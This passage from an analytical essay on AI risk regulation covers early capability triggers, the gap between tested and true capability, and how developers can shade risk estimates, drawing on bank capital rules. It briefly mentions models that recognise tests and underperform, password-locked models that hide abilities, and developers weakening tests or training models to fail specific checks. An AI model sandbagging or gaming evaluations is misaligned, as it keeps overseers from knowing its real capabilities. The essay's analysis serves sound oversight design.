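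Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly for this reason. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Without a pause, models can keep improving while the company builds safeguards, so the middle term in the buffer calculation matters again. The current version, 3.4, has no numerical buffer, but it suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for AI that automates research.

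### Astra

A rule-out trigger can also come too late. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

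After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. On September 1, OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*).

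Acting on suspicion gained OpenAI 25 days over waiting for that conclusion. But Astra probably already had the capability when OpenAI first became suspicious, so the trigger gave no buffer in capability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at this level, and some internal work had been going on without the stricter controls. A rule-out trigger can take effect only when the latest tests raise doubts. If a model improves a lot between tests, it can go from clearly safe to possibly dangerous in one step. An earlier version of the model might have reached a lower trigger during training, which could have given OpenAI time to tighten its controls before the model gained the capability.

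This is a good reason to use both kinds of early trigger. The lower level protects against fast progress between tests, and the rule-out condition protects against tests that are hard to interpret.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal compliance. By August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because of Astra, which was not involved in the breach in the headline. We know of no new version as of early December 2026.

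### The cost of acting early

The right time to act depends partly on how much the safeguards cost. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a lot to spend on a model that turns out to be harmless, but much less than the cost of shelving it.

A simple calculation shows how cost could set the confidence that a rule-out trigger requires. Let q be the chance that the model has reached the dangerous level, c the yearly cost of the safeguards, and L the yearly loss they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost when qL is greater than c, or

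q > c/L.

The safeguard described earlier costs $50 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for a model past the dangerous level, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year, so the developer should install it once there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the safeguard cost only $5 million a year, the developer should install it at a 1% chance. With threefold errors in the tests, the developer should act at about a quarter of the dangerous level in the first case and a fifteenth in the second. A regulator who is especially averse to catastrophes would act even earlier.

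So safeguards that impose little burden should have very early triggers, and a developer might as well apply the least burdensome to every model. More burdensome safeguards need more evidence to justify them. This supports a series of triggers with gradually stricter safeguards over a single trigger that requires all of them at once.

An early trigger helps only if someone can install the safeguards in time. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. If a trigger requires security of that kind, even a 405× buffer may not leave enough time to build it. The developer would then have to pause or go ahead without it. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic now lists many of the strongest measures as recommendations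 for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

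## Where does the gap between tested and true capability belong?

The buffer calculation included a factor of five for the elicitation gap, the amount by which tested capability falls short of true capability. The correction for this gap should be applied to measured capability, where the error occurs, rather than left to the factor of ten on the estimate or the limit. Evaluators can test whether a correction to a capability score was large enough, but they can't do that for a multiplier on the probability of a catastrophe.

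### Why tests usually err on the low side

A model that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can do so. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the evaluators may not have drawn it out. A test result is therefore mostly a lower bound on ability, and a score can be too low for several reasons:

- Evaluators may write a poor prompt or give the model clumsy tools. One example from METR (2024), in its guidelines on elicitation, is an agent program that accidentally cuts off the task instructions.
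- The test may end too early. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
- Users may find better prompts after release, or build better software around the model.
- Someone may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Anyone can do this if the weights are public or stolen.
- Some models can tell when they are in a test, and may perform below their real ability.

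Tests sometimes overstate capability too, since a model may have memorised the answers or made a lucky guess. METR's guidelines include checks for both. A high score can exaggerate the danger if real targets have better defences than the practice ones, but that is an error in the risk model.

### Correcting the score

In an early example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) corrects for the gap between tested and true capability in the capability score. Evaluators run the model on tasks of increasing length and combine the results into a "horizon", measured in hours of human work. They then adjust the horizon for further scaling or better elicitation and compare the adjusted figure with the thresholds. The acceptable probability of catastrophe and the link from capability to harm are separate inputs.

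Such an adjustment might be made to the success rates in METR's scoring. METR sorts tasks into levels, each four times as long as the one before, adds up the success rates, and raises 4 to the power of the sum to get a time horizon in minutes. In one of its hypothetical examples, a model succeeds at all tasks under 4 minutes, 94% of those from 4 to 15 minutes, 80% from 15 minutes to an hour, 50% from one to four hours, and 10% from four to sixteen hours. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 4^3.34 minutes, or 1.7 hours. If the evaluators think better tools would raise the last two rates to 80% and 40%, the sum becomes 3.94 and the horizon to compare with the threshold becomes 3.9 hours.

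METR's guidelines suggest checking this correction by having another team try to improve the model's performance, and later comparing what the model can do with what the evaluators projected. If the other team reaches six hours, the correction was too small.

The right correction also depends on who is using the model. Suppose amateurs account for 2 of the developer's 3 in 100,000 and well-funded groups for 1, and only the groups can afford the computing time that makes the model more capable. If the extra computing time raises the groups' share fivefold, the total is 7 in 100,000, which is within the limit of 10. Applying the same increase to the amateurs as well would give 15 and block the model.

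For this reason, a range of scores is better than a single corrected one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over the computing budget. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Scores at large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and scores at small budgets are informative about everyone else.

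### One gap, many factors

Suppose the elicitation gap is fivefold, so that a model performs in tests like one with a fifth of its effective compute. If risk is proportional to effective compute raised to the power b, as in the buffer calculation, the true risk is 5^b times the estimate assessors would derive from the test.

The table applies this to the developer's 3 in 100,000. The last column assumes that the other errors in the estimate are typically tenfold (s = 1). A factor of ten would then cover the true risk 84% of the time if there were no gap. The gap changes that chance to Φ(1 − 0.7b), where 0.7 is approximately log₁₀ 5.

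| Power b | Factor that a fivefold gap puts on the risk | Corrected estimate | Chance that a factor of ten on the original estimate is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 7 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 62% |
| 1.66 | 14 | 4 in 10,000 | 44% |
| 3 | 125 | 4 in 1,000 | 14% |

With the same gap, the model's risk is within the limit of 1 in 10,000 if b is 0.5, but almost 40 times over it if b is 3. If the risk jumps when a model masters one crucial step, the gap might make no difference or might hide the whole jump.

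A regulator who covers the gap with a fixed multiplier is implicitly guessing b, how steeply risk rises with capability. Correcting the capability instead still leaves that guess in a risk estimate, because assessors have to turn capability into probability. But it separates the size of the gap, which evaluators can measure, from b, which they can't. With a capability trigger, assessors don't need b to apply the correction, because they only have to compare the corrected capability with the trigger.

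### Counting the gap twice, or not at all

Suppose a regulator's factor of ten combines a factor of five for weak testing with a factor of two for everything else. The developer then tests its model much more thoroughly and finds the missing capability. If b is 1, its risk estimate rises from 3 to 15 in 100,000. Only the factor of two should now apply, which gives 3 in 10,000, the same as before. If the regulator still multiplies by ten, the result is 15 in 10,000, which penalizes the developer for testing properly by making its figure five times higher.

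A buffer can also count the gap twice. If a developer has already corrected its scores fivefold for the gap, it needs a 9× buffer to cover six months between tests and six months of installation, rather than the full 45×.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a factor covers the gap when someone chose it for other reasons. If a regulator picked a factor of ten because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, that uncertainty may use up the whole factor. The number of attackers could also be higher or lower than assumed, whereas weak testing mostly makes the estimate too low. That is why the chances in the last column of the table fall so quickly.

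A company following the EU code of practice could make either mistake. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, Appendix 3.2 calls for companies to minimise under-elicitation in their tests, but the safety margin must also allow for it. Appendix 2.2 calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" against measurement error when a company argues that a new model is as safe as an older one.

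These requirements are compatible if the margin covers only the gap that remains after good testing. The report to the AI Office would be a natural place to state how much of the margin is for under-elicitation and how much under-elicitation the tests have already corrected.

### Early estimates of the gap

In 2023 the gap could be large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as letting it use a web browser or telling it to think step by step, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For example, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the tools helped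 the small model at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains varied enormously between tasks. Training a model on examples of people following instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests.

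Evaluators can't add these 2023 gains to a current model's score, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into models before anyone tests them. One commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because developers now train models so heavily on tasks with checkable answers. For a rough upper bound on messier work, the commenter suggests assuming that a model could do it as well as it does the tasks it trained on.

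### Recovering a hidden ability

Comparing a model before and after an improvement doesn't show how much ability is still missing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the stronger performance without it. Because the stronger performance was known, the study could measure how much each method missed. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the full performance.

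This is encouraging for evaluators who can fine-tune a model and already have examples of good work. It is less relevant to outside testers who can only send prompts, or to tasks that no human can demonstrate. An ability that researchers have hidden may also be easier to recover than one that nobody has noticed. METR's guidelines suggest using a password-locked model to check the whole evaluation procedure. This seems a good idea, because a team that can't find an ability it knows is there shouldn't put much trust in its other negative results.

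### More computing time

The best recent evidence is about computing time. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and could keep submitting new answers. Each model attempted each task ten times.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
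|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models. The mathematics gain was measured on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two more problems solved. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use generous budgets there. Performance in medicine hardly improved even with about 600 times as many tokens.

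Feedback explains some of the differences. In half of the attempts, the models learned whether each answer was right. The chance to resubmit added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9 points without it. Hackers get such feedback automatically, because they can see whether an attack worked, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks to learn of a mistake. Short tests therefore probably understate capability more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

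In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, all ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The larger budget cost about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

The token budget used in testing can determine whether a model reaches a trigger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in expert working time, at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. This was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. These models would have reached an eight-hour trigger only with the larger budget.

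This can be converted very roughly into effective compute. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute when the model runs. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, and would be equivalent to about 0.93 orders of magnitude of training compute, a factor of 8.5. If b is 1, a short token limit alone could use up nearly all of a tenfold margin. This rate can't hold indefinitely, because MIRI also found that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens.

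The gap may be growing. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the past year's progress in hacking looked about 60% faster when models had 50 million tokens than when they had 2.5 million. A correction measured on last year's models is probably too small for this year's.

### Better tools, and diminishing returns

Better agent software seems to matter less, at least for programming. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose software with the specialised tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their models. METR resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat METR's software in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5.

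METR also ran Claude Code with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the result barely changed. It notes that people mostly use these tools interactively, while its tests run the model without human help. Even so, this is good evidence that the gap can be small when the evaluators' basic methods are already sound.

Other studies also found diminishing returns:

- In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving with more tokens on four benchmarks, but beyond some point it was more efficient to start several separate attempts than to extend one.
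- *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised scores on a hacking benchmark but made no meaningful difference on one about investigating attacks.
- *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) looked at agents whose job was to improve other models. On the hardest test, 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents refined their original strategy when they needed a different one.

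Evaluators should be careful when a score stops rising as they add computing time. The model may have reached its real ceiling, or the evaluators may be using the extra time in the wrong way.

Token budgets can also be much larger than AISI's 50 million. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Each attempt can take seven days and use 10 billion tokens, 200 times AISI's budget. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

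One sensible way to judge a test's computing budget is to compare it with the cost of paying a person to do the same work. joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the tasks in one machine-learning benchmark would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but the agents spend at most a few dollars per run. METR's 2024 protocol called for a computing budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour. If an expert costs $100 an hour, that means at least $1,600 for an eight-hour task. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, so even its long tests fall well below this standard.

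### When a test is too easy

Evaluators can correct a score only if it can still go up. If a model solves every task, they know it is at least as capable as the test requires, but not how much more capable.

This has already happened in hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. Only six would take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. AISI concluded that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. Its later estimate of 14 hours at 50 million tokens is longer than any task in the set, so it depends on extrapolation.

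AISI keeps the low token limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and openly says that this understates what the models can do. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but comparing the resulting scores with a trigger without correcting them would be a serious mistake.

Having only a few hard tasks is a problem even when a model passes them all. Six successes on six tasks are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* similarly argues that the error ranges on METR's time horizons are too wide to separate models that plainly differ in ability.

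If a model gets full marks on a test meant to sit below the trigger, the developer can no longer use that test to show how far the model is from the trigger. The developer then needs harder tests, or should treat the model as having reached the trigger. AISI is building harder tests, including simulated company networks with active defences, but models may eventually get full marks on those too. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newest checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

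### Improvements nobody has found yet

Evaluators can't test a model with techniques that don't exist yet. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the evaluator stands in for a future user who wants to do something dangerous. The test puts an upper bound on the risk only if the evaluator is at least as good as that user at drawing out the model's abilities. This may be true at release but no longer true a year later, when the user has better tools and computing costs less.

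Eli and Joel try to forecast these gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. The unit is again the training compute that would produce the same improvement. The forecast is unfinished, and they acknowledge that it includes a lot of guesswork. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer because of these gains.

It is better to state such an allowance as a capability than to include it in the factor on the probability, even though it is much less certain than a correction for short tests. Evaluators can check a forecast such as "We expect this model to improve by a factor of three within a year" and use the result to make a better one for the next model. The forecast also gives the assessment an expiry date. This matters most for models with public weights, because the developer can't withdraw them if the forecast turns out to be too low.

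### What current guidance requires

METR's 2024 guidelines are still among the most practical. Evaluators improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, then measure it on a separate test set. If the model fails a test task for a reason that is easy to fix, such as a refusal that a little training would remove, they fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If the model gets a difficult technical idea wrong, and their work on the practice tasks didn't help with this kind of error, they count the task as a failure.

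Under METR's recommendations, evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that any safety margin covers the gains they expect from more elicitation, scale or time. METR called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The EU code goes further in some respects. Under Appendix 3, companies that sign must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. These methods must match the skill of the attackers in the companies' risk scenarios and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeated attempts, engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most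 evaluations.

This would remove many of the avoidable causes of a low score. But the code sets no minimum token budget, and a company could meet the "state of the art" by doing what its competitors do, even if all of them stop their tests too early. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers report about their testing. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cyber tests and up to five attempts per question in tests about weapons, though a determined attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

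Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. A company that can't find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify whether to do this with a larger correction to the capability score or a larger factor on the probability.

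## Can a developer cancel the margin by changing its estimate?

Yes, if nobody checks the estimate. The comparisons so far mostly assumed that developers report what they believe. Let p be the estimate a developer believes and r the one it reports. The regulator sees only r, and approves the model if

kr ≤ T.

A developer that knows k can report r = p/k. The regulator then multiplies r by k, gets p, and compares p with the original limit, so the margin has no effect. In the running example, the developer would report 3 in a million instead of 3 in 100,000, and the model would pass.

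Any reported risk of 1 in 100,000 or less passes, so the developer doesn't need to divide its estimate by ten. A developer that believed its risk was 1 in 100 could report 1 in 100,000. Dividing the limit by k instead of multiplying the estimate by k doesn't help, since r ≤ T/k is the same inequality as kr ≤ T.

In practice, a developer can probably lower its estimate only so far before someone objects. If it can lower the estimate by a factor of m without objection, its model passes when kp/m ≤ T, so the remaining margin is k/m. Lowering the estimate threefold reduces a tenfold margin to about 3.3, and this reduction is just enough for the model in the running example to pass.

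A regulator who expects this could raise the factor to 30, but honest developers would then have their estimates multiplied by the full 30. If an honest developer reports a risk of 5 in a million, the adjusted figure is 15 in 100,000 and the model fails. A less honest developer that believes its risk is 9 in a million could report 3 in a million. Its model would pass at 9 in 100,000, although it is nearly twice as risky as the first. Honest developers would soon learn to lower their estimates too.

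### Shading without lying

A developer shades its estimate when it reports a lower number than it believes, or chooses assumptions because they lower the number. Choosing assumptions this way is probably the bigger problem, because nobody has to write down a number they think is false. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimation to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

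A developer has several choices to make before it calculates anything:

- Which scenarios count? A developer might include attacks that use its model directly and leave out indirect effects.
- What is the baseline? If criminals could get two-thirds of the same help from a competitor's model, the developer in the running example could claim to add only 1 in 100,000 to the risk, and its model would pass.
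- What is the period? As noted earlier, a twelve-month window can miss weapons that take years to build.

All of these choices can be reasonable. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure the increase in risk over a baseline, but they say it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it includes systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

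The effects of small choices also multiply. Three assumptions that each cut the estimate by a third lower it from 3 in 100,000 to 0.9 in 100,000. If an estimate is the product of five quantities, setting each one 37% lower cancels a tenfold margin.

A developer can bias its estimate downward even if every assessor is honest. Suppose it asks five independent assessors, whose errors are typically tenfold and equally likely to be too high or too low, and submits the lowest estimate. That estimate will typically be about 14 times too low, which more than cancels the margin.

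A regulator can prevent some of this by fixing the scenarios, baseline and period in advance, and by requiring developers to submit every estimate they commission. Developers could still skew the quantities inside the risk model in their favor.

### Why a clean record proves little

One might hope that experience would expose a developer that shades, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

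0.99999¹⁰ ≈ 99.99% if the claim is right, and

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0% if the risk is a hundred times higher.

A regulator who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would be only 50.2% confident in the developer's claim after ten years without a catastrophe. The record would have to run for about 3,000 such years to be 20 times more likely under the claim than under the higher figure. Even if regulators pooled the records of a hundred models, they would still need 30 years, and the method would work only if the risks were independent and the developers had all understated their risk to the same degree.

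A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since it is a hundred times more likely under the higher figure, but by then the margin would already have failed.

Smaller events are more useful, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Suppose a developer's risk model implies about two failed attacks a year by people using its AI, and investigators find eight in one year. If the model were right, the chance of finding at least eight would be only about 1 in 1,000. But this checks only one part of the calculation, and a developer could still understate parts that these counts don't test, such as the chance that a failed attack would have succeeded.

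### How bank regulators used a multiplier

The closest evidence comes from banking, where regulators have multiplied banks' own risk estimates since the 1990s. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money if its risks look small.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, agreed to let banks use their own models to set the capital they hold against trading losses. A bank estimates its "value at risk", the ten-day loss it should exceed only 1% of the time, and holds a multiple of the average of its recent estimates. Under the rules published by the Bank for International Settlements, supervisors set the multiple for each bank, with "an absolute minimum of 3".

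The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives reasons for the factor that an AI regulator would recognize. Extreme price movements are more common than many models assume, the past does not always predict the future, and models can't capture exceptional events. Many banks complained that the factor was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one.

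The Basel Committee also made the factor depend on results. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), a bank compares its estimate for each day with what it gained or lost. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate estimate two or three times. Up to four such breaches leave the factor at 3. Five raise it to 3.4, nine to 3.85, and ten or more to 4. A bank with five to nine breaches can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound.

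The table shows how well one year of this test detects shading. The probabilities are the Committee's, and the first column assumes that trading results follow a bell curve.

| Loss estimate too low by | Share of days it covers | Chance of four breaches or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 89% |
| 12% | 98% | 44% |
| 19% | 97% | 13% |
| 25% | 96% | 3% |
| 29% | 95% | 0.5% |

An AI developer could understate its risk estimate by 99% and still have a clean record after a century, whereas a bank that understates its estimate by 29% will almost certainly face questions within a year.

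The penalty was fairly mild, though. The Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty estimate back up to roughly the 99% standard, so a bank that lowered its estimate slightly would eventually hold about as much capital as an honest estimate required, and would have held less until then. A bank that lowered its estimate a lot could hold less capital even after it was caught. If it halved its estimate, it would have about 30 breaches a year and a factor of 4, so its capital would be 4 × ½ = 2 times the honest estimate, instead of 3 times. The main deterrent was that supervisors would investigate and could forbid the bank to use its model.

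### Did banks shade their estimates?

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They counted how often trading losses exceeded the banks' own value-at-risk estimates. A riskier bank should report a higher estimate but should not exceed it more often, so extra breaches suggest that the estimates were too low.

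Over the whole period, the banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected if their estimates were accurate. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. This comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them.

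Begley and colleagues tested whether weak banks just had worse models in bad times by comparing banks just below and just above the threshold of five breaches a year. A bank just below it has a strong reason to avoid another breach, while one just above it already bears much of the burden of extra scrutiny. The two groups' models should be about equally good, but banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter, which is hard to explain by bad modelling alone.

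Two other studies looked at loans, where a bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower defaults helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used large loans made jointly by several banks to compare 15 banks' estimates for the same borrower at the same time. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default, by as much as one percentage point. That is enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan, and so the capital it requires, by 33%.

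Those banks could have been less cautious rather than less honest. But the pattern appeared even within a single bank as its capital changed, and it was strongest for privately held borrowers, for whom outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates.

In Germany, regulators approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time after 2007, so for a few years a bank's own estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared estimates from the 45 banks that used this system. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the capital requirement. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion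 more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans where their estimates were too low, so they seem to have known these loans were risky. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. The estimates were worst for loans made afterwards, which suggests banks had learned to lend where their models understated the risk.

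### What carries over to AI

The banking evidence shows that companies understate risk most when they gain most from it, which for a bank is when capital is short. An AI developer would probably gain most when a competitor is about to release a similar model, or when an honest estimate is just over the limit. Banks also understated risk under close supervision, in models that regulators had approved, so approving an AI developer's method in advance won't be enough to prevent it.

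The German result suggests a subtler problem. If a developer's estimate depends heavily on a few biology tests, the developer may train its next model to do badly on them without making the model much safer. The estimate would then become less accurate, even though nobody had changed the formula or any of the numbers.

The measured shading was small compared with a factor of ten. A 29% reduction would lower the running example's estimate to 2.1 in 100,000, and the model would still fail. This is little reassurance, because assessors of AI risk have far more freedom than banks, which had years of data on defaults and had to check their models against it every year.

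Bank regulators eventually limited how much a bank could gain from its own models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from regulators' standard formula. It also sets minimum values for inputs such as the probability of default. The Committee planned to phase in the overall floor from 2022 to 2027, but the timetable slipped. According to freewritings.law (2024), most of the EU's changes to its capital rules were due to take effect in January 2025.

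The Committee restricted or banned banks' own models for some risks. It judged that banks can't reliably model loans that rarely default, though it didn't rule out such models entirely, and BIS's *Credit risk* (2026) includes guidance on checking them. It stopped banks from using their own models for losses from misconduct and failed internal systems. An AI catastrophe is much rarer than any of these events, so by the Committee's reasoning, a developer's own probability estimate should not decide whether its model is approved.

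Simpler rules leave less room to shade estimates. A leverage ratio, for example, requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 3% of its total exposures, however risky it thinks they are. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour this kind of rule because it is more transparent. The closest equivalent for AI is a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do in a test.

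### Gaming an earlier trigger

Developers can game a trigger too, in at least four ways.

The easiest way for a developer to cancel the margin is to test its model weakly. AISI's hacking tests showed that a small token budget can keep a model below an eight-hour trigger that it would reach with a larger budget. By the rough conversion used earlier, the choice of token budget alone could cancel more than the sixfold buffer Anthropic once aimed for.

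The developer can also choose the tests. Suppose a model is exactly at the trigger level, so each of three independent tests has a 50% chance of placing it above that level. The model sets off the trigger only 12.5% of the time if the rule requires all three tests to agree, but 87.5% of the time if one is enough.

A developer could also run its tests three months before training ends and rely on those results at release. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the finished model would have about 1.7 times the effective compute of the version tested.

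Finally, a developer that sets its own trigger can also change it. As described earlier, Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it. Such changes can be justified, but a regulator could require outside approval for them, or apply the old trigger to any model already in training.

The big advantage of a trigger is that an outsider can repeat the test. Suppose the trigger is solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 50%, but its developer reports that it solved only 15 of 50. A fair test would produce a result that low about once in 300 tries. A second team could discover the problem in days, while it might take thousands of years of records to show that a developer had understated the probability of a catastrophe. Outsiders can also examine the rest of a developer's case, as METR did in its 2026 review of Anthropic, which the next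 section describes.

The second team must be good at drawing out abilities, though, because a poor retest could confirm a poor test.

Someone still has to decide what level of capability is dangerous, and a developer could bias that judgment. Koessler and colleagues expect the incentive to be weaker in that decision, because the link between a risk estimate and any particular decision is less obvious. It also helps that a regulator can set the trigger once, with advice from several groups, before anyone knows which model it will stop.

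### Outside estimators

The remedies for shading work differently depending on where the margin is:

| Remedy | Margin on the estimate or in the limit | Margin in an earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do the assessment | Removes the developer's bias, but nobody can check the new figure against results | A second team can repeat the test |
| The regulator decides something after submission | The factor, based on a review of the evidence | The test tasks, so that nobody can train for them |
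| Floors | A minimum estimate based on facts outsiders can check | A minimum testing budget and a minimum correction for the elicitation gap |
| Penalties for understatement | For hidden evidence or conflicting figures | For a result that a retest contradicts |

To prevent artificially low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' figures or require companies to use more assessors, who come from outside the company and have different backgrounds. They think regulators may even have to make their own estimates.

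They also suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each could estimate how much AI adds to the risk at one stage, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily tell which answer would get the model approved. The developer shouldn't combine the answers, because whoever does that can tell.

The regulator should choose the assessors and use the median or average of all their answers. If the developer hires them, it can pick people who tend to give low numbers, and assessors who want more work will notice that low numbers get them hired. In banking, Behn and colleagues found that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits banks' discretion.

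Comparing several estimates for the same model, as Plosser and Santos did for loans, can reveal whose estimates are consistently low. They warn that banks may respond by reporting what they expect other banks to report. AI assessors should therefore submit their figures before seeing anyone else's.

### Factors set after the estimate

Keeping k secret until the developer has submitted its estimate would not prevent shading on its own, because it would give the developer a reason to shade more. Suppose the regulator will set k to 3 or 30 at random. If the developer honestly reports 3 in 100,000, it has a 50% chance of approval. If it shades the estimate to 3 in a million, it passes with either factor.

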